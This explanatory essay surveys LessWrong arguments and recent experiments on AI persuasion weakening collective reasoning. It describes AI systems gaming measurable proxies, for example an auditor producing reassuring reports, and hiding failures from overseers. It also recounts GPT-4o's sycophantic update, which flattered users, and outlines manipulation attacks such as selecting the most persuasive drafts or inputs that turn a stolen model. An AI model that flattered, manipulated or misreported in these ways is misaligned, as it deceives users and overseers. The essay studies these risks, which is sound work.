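# LessWrong writers on AI persuasion and the weakening of human reasoning

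## Why persuading people is easier to optimise than helping them find the truth

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded it in 2009 as a spin-off of the group blog Overcoming Bias. It became a hub of the rationalist community, a loose movement whose members study biases in human judgement and try to correct for them. The forum has been prominent in discussions of whether advanced AI could end in disaster. In the familiar scenario, an AI seizes power. Since 2018 several of the forum's writers have described a less dramatic harm, in which AI weakens people's ability to work out together what is true and what to do about it.

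A few terms recur in their arguments. A *meme* is an idea, phrase, practice or belief that spreads as people copy it from each other. *Collective epistemology* means how well a society finds out what is true and notices its problems, which it can do poorly even if its members are clever. A *proxy* is something measurable used in place of something hard to measure, such as reported satisfaction in place of a good life. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Some of the damage these writers describe could begin before AGI exists.

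Four prominent versions of the argument differ on who does the persuading. Paul Christiano describes many AI systems, each increasing some easily measured number, with nobody intending the overall result. Daniel Kokotajlo expects rival ideologies to compete using ever better persuasion technology. Wei Dai worries about attackers who deliberately use AI to mislead people. The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a culture that no longer depends on people to make it or pass it on.

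Yudkowsky's *Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?* (2018) is a forerunner of this argument. It suggests that so many memes compete so intensely on the internet that the pleasing ones crowd out careful reasoning.

### You get what you measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is an essay by an AI alignment researcher about what might happen if researchers fail to get AI systems to try to do what people want. Part I is about goals that are easy to measure, and Part II is about AI systems that come to seek influence and may suddenly stop behaving as intended.

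In Part I, Christiano argues that persuasion is easier to optimise because its success is easier to measure. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many pitches and keep whatever works, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for the action that leads him to vote for her. Both methods suit any goal whose success shows up quickly and is easy to record. They don't suit the goal of helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether her winning would help create the kind of society he wants. The consequences take years to appear and are hard to separate from other events, so Bob may never be sure that he chose well. Christiano concludes that trial and error cannot work here, and that the helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

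It is easy to measure whether someone has been persuaded, but hard to measure whether they have been helped to figure out what is true. Christiano credits this example to Wei Dai. Similarly, a survey can record whether people report more satisfaction with their lives, but not whether they live well, and police can reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any.

Organisations have always found measurable goals easier to pursue than other goals. Machine learning widens this gap because it lets people search a huge number of strategies and possible actions, which requires a way to score them. More computing power therefore improves persuasion more than understanding. Christiano writes that people's thinking and discussion about the future they want currently has a powerful influence on where society goes. It could lose that influence without getting any worse, if it became weak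 compared with machine reasoning in pursuit of measurable goals.

Christiano expects people to use AI to pursue proxies for what they care about, which will work for a time. A police force that uses AI to cut complaints and raise the public's sense of security can start by policing better. Once those improvements run out, the easiest way to improve its score is to hide failures and suppress complaints. Laws can similarly come to seem as if they address real problems, which Christiano expects to end in "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems". Of his examples, this one bears most directly on collective epistemology, because a society that cannot perceive its problems will not notice failures in policing or anywhere else.

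Christiano thinks people will fix the proxies for a while by spotting manipulation, choosing better measures and banning the worst practices. But each fix depends on someone noticing that a measure no longer tracks what it used to, and the system keeps getting more complex. Eventually the fixes become too hard for human reasoning and have to be found by trial and error too. An automated auditor, for example, might learn to produce the reports that its overseers find most reassuring. The overseers would then have the original problem again, this time with the auditor. Any large-scale reform would also face resistance from millions of optimisers whose scores it threatens.

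There may also never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In Christiano's story, people do get richer for a while. Educated people disagree about whether there is a problem, and for good reasons. What the AI systems do looks much like corporate lobbying, and it is arguable whether their long-run purposes are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Much of the wider public has a vague sense of trouble and backs reforms that miss the cause. A state that slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. The states that carry on look prosperous, but the system optimises partly for that appearance.

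In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything, and who cannot find out whom to hold accountable. He also described a related risk to humanity's values. A society whose thinking goes wrong will approve of where it ends up, and there is nobody outside it to say that it should try again.

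### The experimental evidence

Researchers have since run the easy half of the Bob and Alice example as an experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies, with 76,977 British adults, of language models that tried to change people's minds on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Such ratings are enough to train a model on, and the team used 56,283 further conversations to build one that predicted how far each reply would shift a person's belief. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to shift belief the most.

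This is almost exactly Christiano's method of modelling Bob and searching for what persuades him. It raised the opinion shift produced by a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The leading commercial models gained far less, 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that those models' replies are more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing among them. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive past conversations brought no significant gain. Where the study's training and prompting methods made models more persuasive, they also systematically made the models' claims less accurate.

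El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar side effect in a setting even closer to Bob's. They had two small open models write campaign messages from candidates' biographies. Twenty simulated voters, each a language model playing a persona, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winning messages. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the voters' stated reasons. The Llama model trained this way won 54.9% of the votes against its untrained version, but the share of its messages that another language model judged to contain disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Such messages appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

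These effects are modest and the pattern has exceptions. When El and Zou trained the same two models to write social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with the Qwen model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the Llama model. The voters were also simulated by software, and El and Zou tested only the sales version of the task on real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

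This evidence supports Christiano's premise about persuasion, but his premise about truth looks a bit too strong. Hackenburg and colleagues had to check 466,769 factual claims to measure accuracy, using language models and professional fact-checkers. Since accuracy can be measured, a developer could reward it too. The contrast between persuasion and truth holds best for what a fact-check leaves out, such as which true facts Bob hears, how much weight they deserve, and whether Alice's programme would lead to a society he wants. For example, a chatbot could pass every fact-check while telling Bob only the facts that favour Alice.

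### What AI adds to an old problem

Institutions pursued flawed proxies for their goals long before AI. Schools teach to the test and companies chase quarterly profits, but critics, courts and voters often correct them. In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2021) pressed Christiano on why AI should be different, and the two debated this at length in the comments.

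Christiano answered that he was not assuming any increase in competition. He expects measurable goals to become easier to achieve relative to unmeasurable ones. Firms, governments and individuals all pursue a mixture of goals. Those that concentrate on measurable goals succeed more often and so gain a growing share of resources. Ngo objected that reality often punishes this, since a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for growth it can sustain. This is true, but Christiano pointed out that long-term survival and money are also easy to measure.

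Ngo also argued that somebody could have written a similar essay a few centuries ago about machines displacing human muscle, and that it too would have given no reason to expect the harms to outweigh the benefits. Christiano's reply is probably the best short statement of what AI adds. He argued that physical power serves one long-term goal about as well as another, whereas automated reasoning may work much better for some goals, especially those that resemble what its makers trained it to do. He did not dispute that AI would help people think and steer, but claimed that human intentions can lose relative influence even while everybody has better tools.

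Ngo's more damaging objection is that the argument conflicts with what advanced AI would be like. Christiano had said that helping Bob takes understanding, which trial and error cannot supply. But a system able to manipulate citizens and capture regulators would already understand the world in detail, so it is unclear why it would be limited to goals that are easy to score. People can follow vague instructions in a field that is new to them. Developers might train an AI to follow instructions on many short tasks and find that it also follows them on long ones, including helping Bob think.

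Christiano conceded that his essay had glossed over this point, which he called the key one. He then argued that the trial and error happens when an AI's makers choose among systems. The system understands what it is doing, but its makers do not, so they have to choose by looking at results. An AI that does what people ask and an AI that does whatever people would rate highly will produce the same results as long as people can judge them well. The results differ where people judge badly, but by then the makers have already chosen a system.

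Ngo thought later checks would catch this. He argued that training needs feedback that takes very little time and effort to collect, but a developer deciding whether to keep a system in service can use slower, more careful measurements, and a system that never trained on those measurements will not have learned to game them. Christiano expected the difference to be small, because developers will also work to make their systems do well on the careful measurements, and even those record how things look to a human. The two did not settle the matter, though Ngo ended up more sympathetic to the argument than he had been at the start. Christiano thought researchers would most likely find ways to make AI pursue goals that are hard to measure, and his essay is about the case where they don't.

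An episode from 2025 partly supports both of them. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts. The company had begun to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), OpenAI launched it anyway because users rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users.

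So the check before release, like the training signal, largely measured whether users liked the answers, and OpenAI gave it more weight than the misgivings of people who had no measurements to support them. This is the pattern Christiano expects. But users complained, partly because flattery is easy to recognise, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Ngo was counting on this kind of later check. Users would not complain in the same way about a chatbot that they rated highly but that left them slightly more wrong about politics every month.

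OpenAI also had an earlier version to go back to, but Christiano told Filan that a society that has handed most of its thinking to AI may have no such option. If nothing else does the work as efficiently, people who distrust the systems have no good way to opt out and would face a hard coordination problem. By the time they are sure things are going badly, the systems may be powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back.

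## Kokotajlo's persuasion tools and the competition between ideologies

In Christiano's story, nobody sets out to weaken people's thinking. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, describes people who do set out to change each other's minds, using technology that keeps getting better at it. Kokotajlo did this work at the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Polaris Research Institute. The essay lists six kinds of persuasion tool:

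- Analyzers extend the focus groups, A/B tests and demographic data with which campaigns and advertisers already design their messages.
- Feeders are the recommendation algorithms that choose people's news and search results.
- Chatbots talk to the target directly. A company could train one to keep users engaged and later retrain it to promote a government or an ideology.
- Coaches read a conversation and advise a human persuader on what to say next.
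- Drugs would make people more suggestible, perhaps before a conversation guided by a coach.
- An "Imperius curse", named after a mind-control spell in the Harry Potter books, is an input that gets its target to agree to a request or switch sides. Kokotajlo presumed that it wouldn't work on humans but might work on AI systems, because an attacker could steal a copy of one and test inputs until something succeeds.

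Most of these tools already existed in weak form in 2020. Defences against them had been improving too, and Kokotajlo was unsure which had improved more. But he thought the balance might shift heavily towards persuasion before AGI arrives, as it arguably had with the printing press and the radio.

One reason is that persuasion could become much more effective. Some strategies may work only in a precise form and on a particular kind of person. Human persuaders don't have the data or the time to find that form, but software with access to millions of conversations might find it. Kokotajlo imagines a tool that draws someone into an awkward exchange about machine consciousness, says something sympathetic and changes the subject. In this scenario, half of the people treated this way go along with an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with a tenth of other people.

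Feedback is also getting faster. People have learned to resist older propaganda, but past propagandists learned slowly and from noisy signals, while the new tools can learn continuously from the whole population. Language models also make it easy to measure something as subtle as a user's ideology, so developers can train systems to change that ideology. This extends Christiano's point about measurable goals to people's beliefs.

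Kokotajlo described all of this as speculation. He expected slow progress and improving defences, with the overall result "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". He did not expect AI-powered memetic warfare, the deliberate use of optimised messages to change what other people believe or value, to drive the world insane, though he had not ruled out something worse than his forecast. He gave a 5% chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment.

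Kokotajlo thought even small gains would matter, and gave the example of an analyzer that makes a group's memes spread 10% better. Suppose two memes start with equally many followers, and one gains 10% on the other in every round of copying. After 24 rounds it has 1.1^24, or about ten, times as many followers as its rival, and its share of their combined following has grown from 50% to 91%. This assumes nothing counters the advantage. If the rival adopts the same tactic after five rounds, the lead stops growing at about 1.6 to 1.

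### Fewer ideologies or stickier ones

The essay compares the world's memes to a biological ecosystem, in which some species keep to a niche, some spread and some die out. Ideologies are the main factions in this *memetic ecosystem*. Kokotajlo expects them to use persuasion tools to convert outsiders and to protect their own followers against rival ideas. Each ideology that does this becomes harder to dislodge and better at spreading.

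Kokotajlo thinks ideologies are unlikely to have equally good persuasion tools, because large ones have more money and data to build them with and the tools improve with use. Equally good tools might leave the balance between ideologies unchanged, but he predicts a rapid transition to fewer and more powerful ideologies. He also expects them to have fewer internal splits, because the tools standardise what followers hear.

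Kokotajlo calls this an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes a permanent catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Ideological conflict can lead to war and terror, and even when it doesn't, it suppresses science and makes compromise harder. A society in this state is worse at noticing and solving problems, including the risks of AI. He thinks it would be almost as bad if only the small community that works on AI safety started to reason badly. He adds that the date that matters is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk from AI, which may come well before any takeover, and that worse collective reasoning brings that date closer.

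One reader on LessWrong accepted most of this but doubted that the number of ideologies would fall. The reader thought the number could stay the same while each ideology became harder to leave. Debate would then get harder and fewer sources would be trusted across ideologies, much as distrust of health advice hampered the response to Covid. Kokotajlo conceded that he may have been wrong to emphasise the number. The same reader asked why the subtitle was "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" when the essay describes people gaining power over other people. Kokotajlo called the subtitle a mistake in retrospect, though he still thought that the use of AI to entrench an ideology could count as a strange case of AI takeover.

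This concession improves the argument. The prediction of fewer ideologies depends on who gets the best persuasion tools, but for ideologies to become stickier, people only need to use the tools on their own side. Kokotajlo thought many would, to strengthen their faith in what they already believe. Since everyone is wrong about something, they would all entrench some of their errors.

Kokotajlo also raised a more hopeful possibility, that truth wins when every side has powerful tools for making arguments. He judged this possible but improbable, because two decades of widespread internet use had not had that effect. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that new media may begin with a few dominant voices and become more truthful as others join. Kokotajlo replied that science, business and sports betting do seem to favour truth on the whole, but religion and politics don't. In science,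 business and sports betting, being wrong mostly has consequences that people notice, so better arguments might help there but make little difference in politics.

Another LessWrong reader commented on the essay that any large change in technology, not just AI, can alter which values are "attractive", meaning that they tend to win when people argue and recruit. Education can do this too, and it also makes people better at arguing. The commenter expected the values that win after such a change to resemble those that were already common, because persuaders do better when they push values that people find appealing. Nobody, for example, would persuade humanity to fill the world with paperclips. The usual hope is that human deliberation makes wiser versions of current values more attractive, and the worry is that this might stop being true under new conditions. People whose values have changed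 would not want to change them back, so the commenter thought it reasonable to care a great deal about how values change.

Kokotajlo agreed that his subject was memes and ideologies more than AI, and that the outcome would not be paperclips. But he doubted that attractive values would stay close to familiar ones, because the competition between memes never settles if technology changes faster than they can adapt. Even in a stable environment, he saw no reason to assume that attractive values are good ones. He thought persuasion was special because it strengthens ideologies directly and favours whichever of them control the technology platforms. The commenter is probably right that the general problem is older and wider than AI. Whether AI makes the problem worse is still an open question, which experiments can partly test.

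### How persuasive AI has become

Kokotajlo expected the gains to come from strategies fitted to particular people. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on personal details such as age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than the bare instruction.

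Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found no evidence that tailoring a message made it much more persuasive than a generic one. They found little benefit from interaction either, but the evidence on this conflicts. In the Hackenburg experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

So AI could become more persuasive, mainly by giving people more information, but its accuracy fell as it did so. In fact-checks, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when its instructions stressed information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points. With that combination, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% across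 all conditions. The errors appear to be a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. The strongest of these persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's attitudes 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points.

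The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. They invited 43 of the debaters back, let them practise against the AI and showed them what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. These debaters still did 4.1 points worse than the AI. In a separate condition, the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, so that it sent about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of about 294 words almost at once. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

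This supports the premise that persuasion can become very strong before AGI. It counts against the idea of hidden strategies that are especially effective on particular people, since an AI arguing at human pace did no better than a well-prepared person. Other results also suggest that current models are strong persuaders. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). In the last of the 2026 debater team's four studies, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

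The evidence is mixed on whether truth wins. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their conversation partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. A side with a weak case and a fast model might therefore do about as well as a side with a strong case. But *Just the Facts (2026)* found that AI conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories mainly through evidence. An AI that gave relevant facts without being told to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, roughly as much as one that was trying to persuade. Still, the debater team notes that other experiments have used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories, so being right may help a side but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

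### Whether the effects last and spread

Stickiness requires that beliefs stay changed. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted its participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The effect of one conversation evidently fades, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would have a lasting effect.

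Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to daily life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

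This is the strongest evidence against the more alarming versions of the argument. A chatbot can't make people sit through a political debate, and it has little effect when it discusses politics only if the topic comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Kokotajlo's point about small gains could still support a mild version of the argument. A gain of 1 point every eight weeks would come to 6 or 7 points in a year if the gains added up, but nobody has shown that they do, and the decay in the 2026 follow-up makes steady accumulation doubtful. Warnings can also reduce the effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion (2026)* found that they removed about 2 points from a shift of roughly 8.

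The experiments largely don't test two parts of Kokotajlo's argument. They measure what people think after talking to an AI, but the tenfold example depends on how often people pass a meme on. The covert chatbot also argued against its users' beliefs, whereas Kokotajlo expects ideologies to use persuasion tools on their own followers as well. This is the more plausible route to stickiness, because people who seek out an AI that agrees with them might willingly talk to it about politics every day. The eight-week result provides little evidence about this route.

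The evidence is mixed on whether there will be fewer ideologies. The small open model caught up with GPT-4o, which shows that groups without much money can have good tools. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more computing power for training would add only 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were similar in size and differed in their later training were 3.5 points apart, which favours companies with the best training methods. The 2026 paper adds that even if everyone had access to the same models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will argue for. This is close to Kokotajlo's remark about the ideologies that control the platforms.

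### The forecasts for 2026

Kokotajlo used these ideas in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a story with dates that described what he then considered his median expectation for the future. In it, AI-powered propaganda improves surprisingly fast. People gather in a few very large filter bubbles, partly because small organisations find it easier to use the big companies' models, and accept their slant, than to build their own. By 2026 the internet has split into territories controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, and people look back on 2021 as a better time.

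The story correctly predicted that the technology would improve, but from what is visible so far, it overestimated how much people would use the technology to persuade. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns in the 2026 US midterms still experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

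An effect of a few points that fades within months would be hard to spot in an election result, so this silence is compatible with the mild deterioration Kokotajlo predicted in 2020. It fits poorly with the story, where propaganda shapes most of what people see online. The forecast about territories is harder to judge. China had a separate, censored internet long before 2021, so that part of the forecast carried little risk. Leading Western chatbots don't divide neatly into camps. In the 2026 experiments, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all argued for the stances the researchers gave them.

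About a year after *Persuasion Tools* was published, a reader reviewed it and drew some concrete predictions from it. Kokotajlo found them reasonable but expected them to take "more like five years" than two, which means roughly the end of 2026. He was also unsure whether chatbots would ever become a big deal, and thought that the best persuasion tools were, and might always be, of other kinds. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, so he underestimated their reach, but he may still be right about their influence. In the original essay, he worried more about biased selection in news feeds than about outright falsehood, and a feed can show users political content even if they never bring up politics.

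## Wei Dai on telling manipulation from good argument

Persuasion experiments measure how far people change their minds, but not whether they were right to. On moral and philosophical questions, there is no agreed way to check. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on cryptography, digital currency and decision theory, focuses his argument on this problem. He thinks people can't reliably tell a good argument from one that is merely persuasive, and so don't know how to build an AI that does it for them.

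In 2018 Dai compared human values to machine-learning systems, which often work well on inputs like their training data but badly on unfamiliar ones. Attackers can also search for *adversarial examples*, inputs that look harmless but make a system fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. He suggested that they produce sensible results only in a small range of situations and nearly random ones outside it.

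Dai argued that AI could corrupt people's values by accident, even while trying to help. It might give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or create entertainment far more addictive than today's games and social media. An AI trying to work out what someone most wants may in effect be searching for inputs on which that person's values fail. It might also answer a moral question with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai granted that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but expected AI to speed up such inventions more than people's understanding of how to handle them.

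People could also use AI to corrupt each other's values on purpose. If many AIs serve different owners, each owner can gain by shifting other people's values in a direction that suits the owner, even if those people lose more than the owner gains. As in Christiano's example of Bob and Alice, success at persuasion is easy to measure, so an AI can learn manipulation by practice. Learning to defend against manipulation is harder, because it is unclear what separates manipulation from useful discussion.

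Dai also thinks that agents with simple values have an advantage in this contest. Someone who only wants to increase the glory of their god sees no need for further moral development. They can tell their AI to block every message that might change their mind, and in their own view they lose nothing. Someone who is unsure what is right has to stay open to argument, which also exposes them to manipulation. If Dai is correct, people who have stopped thinking about their values have an advantage whether or not those values are good.

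Several readers thought the comparison with machine learning was too pessimistic. One pointed out that people keep each other in check and are much smarter than the systems that adversarial examples fool. Another noted that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in. Dai replied that intuition and reasoning can both go wrong in the same direction, and cited Nazism and cults as cases where human persuaders had already exploited this.

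*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay based heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, adds an evolutionary argument. Our ancestors would have gained a lot from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so an untrusted stranger shouldn't have easy ways to change what someone does. The essay rates the threat from persuasion as perhaps a tenth the size of more standard alignment failures. But its evolutionary argument is about short encounters with strangers. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, and the essay suggests that AI companions and assistants could play a similar role.

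Another reader asked what it would mean for someone's values to fail, since they are the standard by which that person judges everything else. Dai wasn't sure how to make the idea precise, but didn't think near-random responses to strange situations should count as someone's real values. This difficulty affects the whole argument, because manipulation here means influence that works by leading people into what they would themselves regard as an error. That definition assumes there is a fact about what they would regard as an error after enough thought.

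### Two lasting defences

Dai thinks the only defences that would last are filtering messages by sender and filtering them by content. A sender filter can't simply trust familiar people, because an AI may already have won over a friend or adviser, or someone may have taken over their account. To be safe, people would have to block everything from outside a closed circle of trusted people and AIs. Dai doubts that he could ever work out his own values without talking to other people, so he thinks this isolation would badly harm a person's moral development. It could also harm society. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes people who fear another group's AI and so shield themselves and their children from everything outside their own ideology. In the extreme case, society splits into isolated groups that can barely cooperate.

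A filter that judges messages by their content needs a standard for telling correct arguments from merely convincing ones. Fact-checkers have a workable standard for many factual claims, but Dai thinks finding one for philosophical claims would require solving *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct.

### The exchange with Christiano

Kokotajlo expected defences to improve along with persuasion tools, and Christiano has described how they might. In 2021 Christiano published a story in which AI systems run an economy that people no longer understand. Dai asked in the comments what stops its people from going "collectively insane" as nations, factions and individuals aim AI-powered propaganda at each other. Christiano answered that the AIs in the story are aligned well enough to defend against this, so most people never encounter hostile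 content.

He compared messages to bullets, saying that attackers usually can't force information in front of someone, just as they usually can't shoot them. In the future he imagined, people ignore most messages from strangers. Senders normally have to accept legal liability or put down a deposit, which they can lose if the recipient would, on reflection, judge the message harmful. This makes attacks expensive even if the defender catches only a few, or catches them late. AI systems also read most messages first and tell the recipient what effect the sender intends.

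Christiano's main claim was that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. If an attacker can predict that a message will make someone act for a reason they wouldn't endorse, an equally capable defender can predict it too. He expected some people to protect themselves poorly and lose their influence over the future, at least for a while. He thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with but not especially hard in principle, and he compared it to computer security.

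Dai then described a scenario in which he would tell his AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, possibly for years, to get Christiano to believe some ideology and spread it to friends. He asked how Christiano's AI would distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about right and wrong, and asked for one example of a sentence the AI might use to warn Christiano.

Dai also tried to design such a filter. In his design, Christiano's AI could model what an uncorrupted Dai would say and flag anything unusual. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Dai reached an unexpected moral conclusion, his own AI might warn him that if he mentioned it, Christiano's AI would flag it and might block him. Moral progress would then depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people think. Bad filters might also become permanent, because nobody could tell whether someone proposing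 a better one was trying to help or to attack.

Christiano wanted his AI to judge messages by their effects, without having to decide whether the sender was malicious. If a message would lead him to a false conclusion, his AI could explain the error. If it contained a threat, his AI could help him follow his preferred policy on threats. Dai replied that he was thinking of a conversation that looks like normal philosophy but that an AI has optimised to lead to a chosen conclusion. The conclusion may be false, but neither Christiano nor his AI could find the mistake unless they already knew which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth.

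Christiano said he had misunderstood and had been thinking of attacks on people going about their ordinary business. In his story, people put off moral deliberation until after the singularity, a period of extremely fast technological change, so the attack Dai described would come later. He worried more that people might not wait, and might keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them from those arguments. This seems likely, since people have never stopped arguing about morality during earlier upheavals.

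### When the defender knows what the attacker knows

Christiano also gave a simple case in which a defence should work. Suppose an AI tries to act on the judgement its user would reach after ideal deliberation. Nobody can carry out that deliberation, so the AI estimates the ideal judgement from the one the user actually reaches. An attacker sends the user a message to distort the actual judgement, hoping to distort the AI's estimate too. Christiano claimed that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push its estimate in a direction the attacker can predict.

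The reason is a basic rule of probability. A good estimator never expects its next estimate to be higher or lower than its current one, because if it did, it would already have changed the current one:

expected estimate after the message = estimate before the message

The attacker chose the message using only information that the AI also has, so the AI learns nothing new about the ideal judgement from that choice. If the message predictably raises the user's confidence by five points whatever the truth is, the AI subtracts five points. It also treats the user's opinion as less informative than before.

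The assumption of equal knowledge matters because it leaves the AI with no new facts to learn from the attacker. But people discuss hard questions with others partly because others know things they don't. Christiano acknowledged that other people's behaviour is also evidence about the ideal judgement, and that an attacker may know more about those people than the defender does. He guessed that this was Dai's real concern.

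Dai also listed the lack of a definition of ideal deliberation as a complication, and it seems at least as serious. An attacker can't steer the estimate of an AI that follows the rule, but the estimate could still be bad. An AI that never changed its estimate would be just as hard to steer. To estimate well what ideal deliberation would conclude about morality, an AI would need some grasp of good moral reasoning, and according to Dai, nobody knows how to give it that.

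### An attacker with ten drafts

Christiano then described a more specific attack, in which the attacker drafts a few things a person might naturally say and sends the one that moves the target furthest towards some conclusion. No single message is suspicious, but the errors add up. He expected a defender to notice after a few messages that the messages kept pushing in the same direction.

An invented example shows when this works. Suppose the push from each natural reply follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so honest replies push towards the conclusion as often as away from it. An attacker who drafts ten replies and sends the strongest gets an average push of about 1.54. One such message is weak evidence of manipulation, because about one honest reply in 16 pushes at least that hard. After four messages, though, the attacker's pushes add up to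 about 6.2 on average, while the total for four honest replies has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. After 20 messages, the attacker's total is about 31. The standard deviation for 20 honest replies is about 4.5, so this is almost seven standard deviations above the honest average.

The defender can only work this out if it knows that honest replies average 0. If the conclusion were correct and honest replies favoured it by 1.54 on average, twenty of them would also add up to about 31. The defender never sees the nine drafts that the attacker discards each time, so it can't tell selected replies from an honest case for a true conclusion. The attacker's messages would vary less than honest ones, but the attacker could disguise this by sometimes sending a weaker draft.

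Christiano granted this exception. A capable defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder, but it may not know whether a strong push is surprising or is what good reasoning would produce. He thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the user and their AI don't, or when the user wants the AI to defer to a process involving other people. But moral and political discussion is often like this, so the exception covers much of what worries Dai.

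So far, the attack has been less powerful in practice than in the example. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, leading chatbots gained very little from choosing the most persuasive of several drafts. Christiano's defences also look promising against threats, scams and false claims, where people broadly agree on what counts as an error.

### Can anyone solve metaphilosophy?

In a November 2025 discussion about extremely persuasive AI, Dai described a defence he calls "metaphilosophical paternalism". An AI with a true theory of metaphilosophy would support people's reasoning and correct their errors, whether these came from an attacker or from the people themselves. Dai hoped the theory could become about as uncontroversial as the methods of mathematics and science today, so that nobody would have to impose it.

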